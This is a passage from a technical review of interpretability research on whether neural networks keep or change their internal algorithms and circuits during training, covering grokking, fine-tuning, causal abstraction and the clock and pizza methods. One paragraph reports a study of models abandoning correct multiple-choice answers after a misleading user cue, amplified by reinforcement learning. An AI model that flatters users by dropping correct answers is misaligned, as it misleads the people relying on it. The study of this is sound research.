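$$L = (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2, \qquad E_{\text{CIWL}} = \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2$$

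where the starred vectors are the correct values and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Each error *E* reaches zero only when all three parts of a strategy are right. Vector *d* has 160 entries and *a* has 20, so CIWL takes longer to learn. With $\mu$ = 0.1, a model that has perfected in-context learning still has a loss of a tenth of the CIWL error. Further training removes this remainder by building up *d*, and the last term, which penalizes having *a* and *d* at once, then pushes *a* to zero.

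If $\mu$ is zero, either strategy alone can eliminate the main loss, and the faster one stays. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, which may make it slightly less accurate than looking up a fixed label. To test this, Singh and colleagues made the earlier drawing identical to the new one, and in-context learning lasted to the end of training. In-context learning also showed no decline in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, but this is weaker evidence, because it fades slowly in that model and had not disappeared completely on the original data either.

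Shared parts can't explain every case in which in-context learning fades. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same fading in models that never form induction heads, including a one-layer transformer. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes instead that the model first learns a simplified version of the memorizing solution, which happens to generalize. On that view, the early strategy is an unfinished form of the later one and doesn't compete with it. Neither paper contradicts the parameter-mixing experiments, which show where this particular model changed.

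### Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, a model fits its training data early but generalizes to new data only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

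The finished model treats numbers as angles. For each of five frequencies *k*, the logit of a candidate answer *c* includes a multiple of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum when *c* is the right remainder. Wrong answers can score well at one frequency but not at all five. To see when the model began to use this method, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. A model that has only memorized the pairs should hardly notice. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, this "excluded loss" rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The model was therefore changing how it answered questions that it already got right.

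Accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped only afterwards, as the memorizing components shrank. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, because the general method works with smaller parameters than memorization does. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, their models did not grok. Weight decay, which might move a role between heads in Pythia, can evidently also make a small model switch algorithms.

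Continued training can also make a model that has generalized go back to memorizing. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this "ungrokking" happens when researchers continue training the model on a smaller dataset, and that an account based on the two methods' efficiency under weight decay correctly predicted it.

### Fine-tuning that keeps the algorithm

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) tested whether training on new data changes the method a model already uses. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q," and the model must say what one of them contains. They found a circuit of 72 heads for this task in Meta's Llama-7B, then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with all other heads mean-ablated.

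| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored about zero. In Goat-7B, the original heads account for 7 of the 16 percentage points gained, and the rest depends on additional heads. A new search in each of the two arithmetic models found a circuit of 175 heads that contains most of the original 72. The overlap with the original circuit is at most 72/175, about 0.41, and a researcher who looked only at that number might conclude that the models use a new method.

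Prakash and colleagues identified heads that carry the position of the right object and patched in their output from another prompt. If the original prompt asks about the first box and the other prompt asks about the third, the model should then name the third object in the original prompt. All four models did, so the heads carry a position and not the name of the box or object. The added heads had the same functions as the original ones. Taking the output of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model and patching it into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model.

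This is good evidence that the algorithm survived while performance improved. However, the test did not work on one group of heads, which the researchers labelled only from its attention patterns. The base model could also do the task already, so it had a method worth keeping.

### Fine-tuning that rewires the circuit

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied fine-tuning on tasks that the base models did badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18% to about 80%. They ran EAP-IG at successive checkpoints, kept the top 5% of edges and counted how many components and edges changed from one checkpoint to the next. In the three tasks they highlight, edges changed at two to three times the rate of components,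 and the changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components.

Edges would probably change faster in any case, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and ten are removed and replaced by ten new ones, that counts as 20 edge changes and no component change. The corrupted prompts for addition and subtraction also swap the operation, such as from plus to minus, so EAP-IG assigns no importance to steps that come out the same in both prompts, such as processing the numbers before the sign has any effect.

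Some of the change must be real, because it predicted where extra training capacity would help. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original parameters, and gave larger matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On the task with numbers up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. But they did not assign roles to the heads or test the steps of the model's method, so their results can't show whether the algorithm changed. The model's accuracy was so low at the start that it may have had no reliable method to replace.

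### Results from 2026

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a case in which the heads persist but the behaviour changes. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often the models switched away from a right answer. In three models, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the fine-tuned model barely changed how often it switched. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading cues, made it follow cues in chat format.

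Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, made the cues more effective in two model families. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage, which moved the effect of suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how strongly the model uses an existing route. The result is specific to multiple-choice questions, because the same heads had only a modest effect on free-form answers.

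A larger change in training had larger effects. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two ordinary language models with versions that other developers had retrained to fill in masked tokens over several steps, which can read text on both sides of a gap. Two of the four tasks, indirect objects and Greater-Than, need only the preceding text. The other two, Countdown (finding an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number) and filling in a missing passage, need the whole sequence.

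The table compares the 1,000 highest-scoring edges before and after retraining. The shift is the change in the circuit's average layer, weighted by importance. A negative shift means the computation moved to earlier layers.

| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen2.5-7B | Edge overlap, Llama-2-7B | Shift in layers, Qwen2.5-7B | Shift in layers, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.19 | 0.09 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
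| Greater-Than | 0.29 | 0.05 | −4.3 | −5.6 |
| Countdown | 0.01 | 0.03 | −11.7 | −11.8 |
| Missing passage | 0.23 | 0.02 | −9.9 | −9.2 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the retrained models largely keep the old pathways on tasks that need only the preceding text. The shifts in depth support a difference between these tasks and those that need more than the preceding text. The overlaps don't, because in the Qwen pair the missing-passage task kept more edges than the indirect object task did. The researchers analysed only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, so behaviour was constant in that limited sense. They didn't test whether the steps of the algorithm stayed the same.

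### Different methods for different inputs

A single model can also use different circuits for different versions of a task. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2b 64 classes of addition problem, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. For each class, they patched every attention head in turn and recorded how much it helped restore the right answer. The maps of important heads fell into three groups: problems whose numbers have equal lengths, problems in which one number has a single digit, and all the others.

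Sun and colleagues describe the jumps between these groups as changes of algorithm. But they define the model's algorithm for a class as its smallest circuit, so different heads count as a different algorithm. The heads in Pythia-160m show that different heads can carry out the same algorithm. The study also patched only attention heads, not MLPs, and the model's accuracy varied across the classes, which may have changed the maps. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms still have to be worked out.

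*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether a circuit found on one version of a task could reproduce the model's behaviour on another. Circuits often could not, and for some pairs of versions, neither circuit worked on the other version. However, no two arithmetic versions in the study formed such a pair, so changing the form of a problem does not always make the model use a new mechanism.

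Gemma's parameters were fixed throughout the experiment, so it could not show change over time. A model could use several methods for different inputs at every checkpoint without any of them changing, just as a person may recall 3 + 4 from memory and add 3,482 and 1,977 in columns for decades. To detect a change over time, researchers have to compare the same inputs at different checkpoints, because a change in the mix of inputs could otherwise look like a change in the model.

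### What separates stable cases from changing ones

| Task | Training data during the period | Performance | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Pythia | Same collection | Broadly level | Same, as far as the ratios show |
| Picture labels | Same kind of sequence | Both strategies fit the training data | Changed |
| Modular addition | Same pairs | Level on training pairs, then a jump on new ones | Changed |
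| Objects in boxes | New | Level or better | Same |
| Arithmetic, Pythia-1.4B | New | Much better | Not tested |

The best-supported difference between models that switch algorithms and models that don't is whether the training data allows several strategies. Singh and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found that changing the data determined whether in-context learning lasted. Having two strategies was not enough to cause a switch, because in-context learning lasted when the drawings were identical, even though CIWL was still possible. The later strategy also had to be slower to learn and better in the end. This is well established for their small model, but nobody has shown it for a language model trained on ordinary text.

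The indirect object algorithm may have been stable because no other method offered an advantage late in training. By 20 million sequences, the picture model had been given each character to label about 1,600 times, so storing its label was useful. A stored answer would not help in the indirect object task, because the right name depends on the sentence. Other methods of solving the task exist, but researchers have not compared how well they would work in Pythia, so this explanation is a guess.

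New training data is a poor predictor of whether the algorithm will change. The algorithm changed in the picture and modular addition models without any new kind of data, and it survived arithmetic fine-tuning in Llama-7B. New data may matter mainly when it makes another strategy better, as in ungrokking. The retrained models in Kong and colleagues' study fit this idea, because they could use text after the gap for the first time. But their data, objective and training procedure all changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

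The evidence on task complexity is weakest. The clearest changes of algorithm come from very simple tasks, although Tigges and colleagues suspected that harder tasks would leave more room for change. This may be only because simple tasks are easier to analyse. Researchers can work out the full algorithm in a one-layer model that adds numbers, so they can recognize a new algorithm when it appears. In a large model on a hard task, they usually know only which components matter. No study listed here varied only the difficulty of a task and tested the algorithm at each level.

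## Whether a network has one identifiable algorithm

Researchers who say that a model kept or changed its algorithm are assuming that it had a particular algorithm at each checkpoint. If two incompatible descriptions fit the same checkpoint equally well, one researcher could report that the algorithm persisted and another that it changed, and neither would be mistaken. To find out how often this happens, researchers need an exact test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Causal abstraction is one well-developed proposal for such a definition.

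### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents its theory as a common language for methods that include path patching, circuit analysis and distributed alignment search. The theory treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as systems in which some values cause others. The algorithm is the high-level model, with a few variables and a rule for calculating each one, and a map links each variable to internal values in the network. If the map is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should affect the answer in the same way as changing the linked values in the network.

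Researchers check this with interchange interventions, which use a base input *b* and a source input *s*. They run the network on *s*, record the values *H* linked to a variable *V*, and run the network on *b* with the recorded values in place. They do the same with the algorithm, giving *V* the value it has on *s*. The network's answer *N* and the algorithm's answer *A* should then match:

$$N(b,\ H \leftarrow H(s)) = A(b,\ V \leftarrow V(s))$$

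Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output after corresponding interventions. A perfect abstraction requires them to match on every allowed intervention, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as aiming for approximate abstraction.

### An example with two algorithms

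Two algorithms can solve the indirect object task. The position algorithm stores whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and outputs the name in the other position. The name algorithm stores the repeated name itself and outputs the other name. Both give the correct answer on every standard sentence, so the model's answers to those sentences can't distinguish them.

Interchange interventions can distinguish between candidate algorithms. For the base sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the table lists three source sentences and the answer each algorithm predicts after the swap. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' results from swapping the output of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads in the same ways. The average logit difference before the swaps was 3.55.

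| Source sentence | Position algorithm | Name algorithm | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | John | 1.77 |
| Mary and John …, John gave | John | Mary | −0.99 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | John | John | −3.16 |

The position algorithm predicts the preferred name in all three rows, while the name algorithm is right only in the last. These results are averages over many sentences, so they don't give an interchange intervention accuracy, but they favour the position algorithm. However, changing only the name halves the logit difference, and the position algorithm has no variable that could cause this. A score that counts only which name the model prefers would miss this effect. An algorithm with both position and name variables would describe GPT-2 small better.

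This test is stricter than measuring how much of the effect comes from heads of each type. The three ratios could stay level even if a model's S-inhibition heads went from carrying mostly position to carrying mostly the name. The swap in the second row would reveal that change, because the model would switch from preferring "John" to preferring "Mary". The test also shows the direction of an effect, which absolute values hide.

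However, it covers only the variables in the algorithm. Neither algorithm here specifies how the model detects the repetition, or whether it copies one name or suppresses the other. The ratios are less exact but cover more of those steps.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like this one single out a unique explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. There are several ways to calculate XOR. For example, one algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accepts either.

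In the first of two searches, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron could represent. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activity above 0.7 counts as "on", the neuron is an AND gate, but with a cutoff of 0.3 it is an OR gate. Both interpretations remain possible if the neurons after it are consistent with either. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

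The other search started from the algorithm. The researchers chose two ways of calculating XOR and looked for sets of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Someone who tested only one algorithm would have concluded that the network used it.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros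 from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could extend any valid circuit through the earlier layers.

These totals overstate the difficulty of comparing checkpoints. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but an algorithm that moves between neurons has still persisted. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with a harmless neuron added. And XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, or 16 pairs of base and source, so a wrong algorithm has fewer chances to fail than it would on a language task, which has many more inputs. The result that two algorithms fit one network perfectly is harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

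### Maps of unlimited complexity

The map can make the test too easy to pass. The simplest kind of map assigns whole neurons to each variable. A linear map first rotates the network's internal vector, so that a variable can lie along any direction in it. Yao and colleagues used a linear map to find the single direction that carries grammatical number in Pythia-1b. Causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. In general, an invertible function $\phi$ converts the vector into new coordinates, researchers swap some of them, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back.

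Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any such function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. One assumption is that no two inputs produce exactly the same internal vector, so the vector identifies the input. A complex enough $\phi$ can then in effect look up the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and choose a vector that leads the network to the algorithm's answer. Because $\phi$ does this computation, the match is not evidence of how the network itself solves the task.

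They tested this on four Pythia models with the position algorithm, using small reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the indirect object task. Yet the non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models before training, when the parameters were random.

The results across checkpoints of Pythia-410m depended on the map. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including the untrained model, and maps of one or two layers reached it later in training. Accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and was close to perfect only at the end. A researcher using the eight-layer map would conclude that Pythia-410m had used the position algorithm from the start, before it could do the task.

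### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also look alike but use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One network used what they call the clock, the method Nanda and colleagues had found in their own modular addition model. Another used a different method, which they call the pizza. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and answered every question correctly.

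The two methods are easiest to follow on a clock face, where each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the clock method adds their angles, 300° and 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at 15°, about a quarter of the way to the edge. For 12 and 1, it lies on the same line but nearly at the edge. All pairs that give 1 have their midpoints on this line, so the line determines the answer. The method is weak near the centre. For example, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The trained networks reduced this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle was not opposite on another.

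For each circle, the methods give a candidate answer *c* a logit proportional to

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where *w* depends on how the circle orders the numbers. For the right answer, the shared factor equals 1. The clock's logit is then the same for every pair, while the pizza's depends on the difference between the two numbers.

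Zhong and colleagues tested for this by dividing the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in the clock network. They also compared how the output responded to small changes in each number's vector. The two responses should be similar if the network takes a midpoint, which treats both numbers alike. Their similarity was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

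The networks differed in one design choice. The pizza network gave every position the same fixed attention weight, while the clock network learned its attention weights. The clock requires multiplying two values, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can calculate easily. When Zhong and colleagues blended the two designs, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as the proportion of learned attention increased. Some networks may combine the methods, using the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task placed the numbers on circles, and the share was lower in deeper networks.

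Unlike the algorithms in the XOR network, the clock and the pizza make different predictions, so researchers can identify which one a network uses, but only if they know that both exist. The description "place the numbers on a circle, combine them, read off the remainder" fits both, so comparing two checkpoints at that level would miss a switch from one algorithm to the other. A partial fit could also mislead. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the logits on single circles in the pizza network. That might have seemed convincing if nobody had tried the pizza formula, which explained 99%.

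### Restricting the map

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this in networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task compares three pairs of vectors. If *p*, *q* and *r* record whether each pair is equal, the answer is "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)". An algorithm can evaluate each bracket and then combine the results (and-or-and), or use the equivalent form "*q* and (*p* or *r*)" (and-or). The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in the second layer, where training had placed the algorithm's variables.

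| Network trained to follow | Algorithm tested | Whole-neuron and linear maps | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | And-or-and | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| And-or-and | And-or | About 0.75 | Nearly perfect |
| And-or | And-or | Perfect | Perfect |
| And-or | And-or-and | About 0.65 | Perfect |

The simple maps identified the right algorithm both times, and the non-linear maps did not distinguish the two. However, training had stored the variables in particular neurons, so a simple map was certain to work for the right algorithm. An ordinary network might store a variable in a form that no linear map can recover. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps for the indirect object task because the results followed the model's performance, but they admit that they can't justify this formally.

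Because the heads may have changed between two checkpoints, researchers could compare them by training a new linear map at each one and testing both the position and the name algorithm. If accuracy fell for the position algorithm and rose for the name algorithm, the model probably changed its method. If accuracy fell for the position algorithm and rose for nothing else, the model might have kept the algorithm but stored its variable differently. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this happened in networks trained on the vector task without a prescribed algorithm. During training, linear maps fitted the and-or-and algorithm better at first and then worse, while non-linear maps fitted it throughout. A slightly more complex map could help separate the two possibilities if it restored the fit for the position algorithm but not for the name algorithm.

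Failing to find an algorithm in a network is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. In one of five copies of Pythia-410m trained from different seeds, even a non-linear map didn't work, although the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues think they may have trained the map poorly.

### New inputs and simpler accounts

Another reply is that a map should work on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even a non-linear map failed on the untrained Pythia-410m. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. Testing maps on new names would therefore stop researchers from attributing an algorithm to an early checkpoint that doesn't use it.

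It would not necessarily settle which algorithm a later checkpoint uses. The non-linear maps in the table above fitted both algorithms on held-out data, though those inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones. Inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree are more useful. For the indirect object task, these are the source sentences in the first two rows of the earlier table. For modular addition, they are pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on a circle. Researchers would need to use the same inputs at both checkpoints.

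A third option is to prefer the simplest account that fits. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. The rule could also make the algorithm appear to change between checkpoints when it has not. Suppose algorithm A needs three heads and algorithm B needs four at one checkpoint, while A needs four and B needs three at the next. The simplest account switches from A to B, although both fit at both checkpoints. Researchers could avoid this by reporting how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map for every candidate at each checkpoint, instead of choosing one.

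Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic position, that an explanation only needs to predict and control the model's behaviour. On this view, it doesn't matter if several explanations are valid. Two checkpoints would use the same algorithm, for practical purposes, if the same intervention on the algorithm's variable had the same effect at both. That standard might be enough for correcting a model's errors, but it would be too weak for predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, where two algorithms that respond alike to the tested interventions could still differ.

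### Replies from 2026

Sun and Toneva's congruity score was partly a response to these results. Since one network can match many algorithms and one algorithm can match many circuits, they argue that comparing individual circuits and descriptions is ill-defined. They therefore compare whole sets of networks that carry out each algorithm. They also prove that similar internal vectors limit how different two algorithms can be, but that the limit becomes looser as the descriptions become more abstract. Their method only partly avoids the problem, because if a model has several valid circuits, the variants they compare depend on which circuit they left intact.

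He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a network's internal workings a limited number of experiments can settle. Their central quantity, $D^*$, is the average information per intervention that separates the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of $\alpha$ takes on average at least

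$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. With an error rate of 5%, that is about 30 interventions if $D^*$ is 0.1 and about 3,000 if it is 0.001.

Whether researchers can identify a network's algorithm can depend on what they measure. He and colleagues describe a network with loops and a chain without them that give identical outputs after a fixed delay. Measuring only the outputs at that delay can't distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

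They also studied the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ only in their random seed. They looked for the smallest set of heads that, when swapped in from another sentence, made the model give that sentence's answer in at least 90% of cases. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the other five needed two, and in each only one of the 10,296 possible pairs worked. This question can have a unique answer because it is narrow, excluding trained maps and covering only the smallest set. But the answer only identifies which heads carry the result, and different algorithms could use the same heads.

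With the threshold raised to 95%, one model's smallest set grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two in the second half of its training. This could be a tiny change, with the best pair's success rate falling just below 95% and then recovering. Such cases also take many interventions to check, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the success rate and the threshold. Checking a success rate half a percentage point above the threshold takes about 100 times as many interventions as checking one five points above it.

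*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers still lack general rules for inferring mechanisms from experimental results, and proposes a repeated process in which new evidence can revise earlier claims. Comparing checkpoints may not require a full set of rules, because researchers can detect a change without finding the one true algorithm. They could fix a list of candidate algorithms, a type of map and a set of inputs, and measure how well each candidate fits at each checkpoint. If a network trained on modular addition switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, the clock formula's fit on a single circle might rise from about 75% to nearly 100%, so researchers could detect the change even if they didn't know about the pizza algorithm.

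## What "the circuit" refers to

Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest subgraph of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. They also report that the circuit for the indirect object task kept its algorithm while its heads changed. Under their definition, a new set of heads is a new circuit, so the word seems to have a second meaning in that report. Other researchers use it in further ways, and whether "the circuit" persists through training depends on the meaning.

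### Four candidates

Most literally, "the circuit" refers to a set of particular components. Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph of the parts of its computation, and a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Each part is a head at one token position. For example, head (9,9) belongs to the circuit at the final "to" but not at "store". The circuit includes 26 heads, which are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and position. On this reading, a different list of parts is a different circuit. Sun and Toneva also define a circuit as a graph of a model's parts, but they don't require it to be the smallest, because finding the smallest one is computationally intractable. Under their definition, adding a part that contributes nothing gives another valid circuit, so a model has many circuits for a task.

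A circuit could instead be a graph of roles, which shows the types of head and how they act on each other. Tigges and colleagues draw such a graph for Pythia-160m, and their three ratios measure its connections. Their comparison of circuits across model sizes also makes sense only for roles, because head (4,6) in Pythia-160m is unrelated to head (4,6) in Pythia-1b.

The third candidate is the algorithm. Wang and colleagues list its three steps separately from the circuit that they claim carries them out. Méloux and colleagues also separate the two, and say a full explanation has a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the circuit and a map from its states to the algorithm's variables. Sun and colleagues, who studied addition in Gemma, instead defined the algorithm as the smallest circuit. The algorithm is more abstract than the graph of roles. For example, duplicate-token heads and induction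 heads are separate types in the graph, but both carry out the step "find the repeated name".

Finally, a circuit could consist of the signals that pass between components, regardless of which components send them. Wang and colleagues note that Olah and colleagues used features as the nodes in an earlier account of circuits. A feature is a meaningful direction in a model's internal vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows both components and features as nodes, and states that a circuit can describe a mechanism.

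### Signals between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these signals in the parameters of GPT-2 small. They started with the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how much of what one head writes a later head can read:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

Here $W_1$ is a matrix of the earlier head, $W_2$ is a matrix of the later one, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise. Pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

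Merullo and colleagues then used the singular value decomposition to split each matrix into 64 pieces:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i \otimes v_i$$

Each piece of the matrix that determines what a head carries across reads along one direction ($u_i$) and writes along another ($v_i$), with strength $s_i$. Looking at individual pieces made the interactions between heads much clearer. One piece of the S-inhibition head (8,6) had a composition score with the name-mover head (9,9) five standard deviations above the average for (8,6)'s pieces.

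Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these pieces by deleting the highest-scoring piece from one S-inhibition head at a time. This generally lowered the name-mover's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%, though the deletion in (7,3) had little effect. They also replaced the whole output of (8,10) with points along a single line. Moving one way along the line made the name-mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were.

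Swapping the signals in these narrow channels between sentences lowered the logit difference by 97.5%, to nearly zero, and changed the answer in 35% of cases. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, inverting the position signal in the heads' full output pushed the logit difference below zero, so the channels seem to carry much of the signal but not all of it.

Merullo and colleagues did not find a narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads with this method. They also could not calculate scores for where a head attends in models with rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding token positions that the Pythia models use. As a result, the method can't show whether the signal from S-inhibition heads to name-movers stayed the same across Pythia's checkpoints.

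### The argument from persistence

The results from Pythia suggest an argument that a circuit can't be a set of heads:

1. The explanation of how Pythia-160m solves the indirect object task stayed true during training.
2. The heads that did the work changed.
3. The explanation describes the circuit.
4. Therefore the circuit is not the heads.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in "the explanation". If the explanation is that head (4,6) copies the name the model should output, the first premise fails, because (4,6) stopped copying names at about 30 billion tokens. If the explanation is that name-mover heads copy the name, it stayed true as far as the ratios show. But this explanation doesn't mention a particular head, so it can be true of one set of heads at 20 billion tokens and of another set at 40 billion.

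Ordinary language works the same way. "The goalkeeper guards the net" stays true when a team changes its goalkeeper at half-time. "The goalkeeper" still refers to a person, but to a different one in each half.

The argument becomes valid with the stronger premise that a single circuit existed at both checkpoints, because one circuit can't be identical to two different sets of heads. But the evidence shows only that the two checkpoints had the same kinds of heads in the same arrangement, which could also be true of two separate circuits. Even if a single circuit did outlast its heads, it could still consist of heads at every moment, as a body consists of cells although it replaces many of them.

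Tigges and colleagues mostly avoid the ambiguity. Their abstract distinguishes the heads from the algorithm by saying that different heads may implement the components over time while the algorithm remains, and their title claims consistency only for circuit *analyses*. But they also describe the ratios as stable once "the initial circuit has formed". By their definition, a new circuit forms whenever the smallest subgraph changes, and they found that the model replaced components throughout training. In that phrase, "circuit" must therefore mean the graph of roles or the algorithm.

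### Three changes to one model

The candidates give different answers about whether a circuit is the same in the following cases.

| Case | Particular heads | Graph of roles | Algorithm | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads in one layer trade places | Different by number, same by parameters | Same | Same | Same |
| Training replaces heads one at a time | Different | Same if the new heads have the same connections | Same | Same if the new heads write the same vectors |
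| Backups work after an ablation | Depends on the definition | Last step changes | Same three steps | Same up to the ablated heads |
| Two separate training runs | Numbers don't correspond | Can be the same | Can be the same | Need aligning first |

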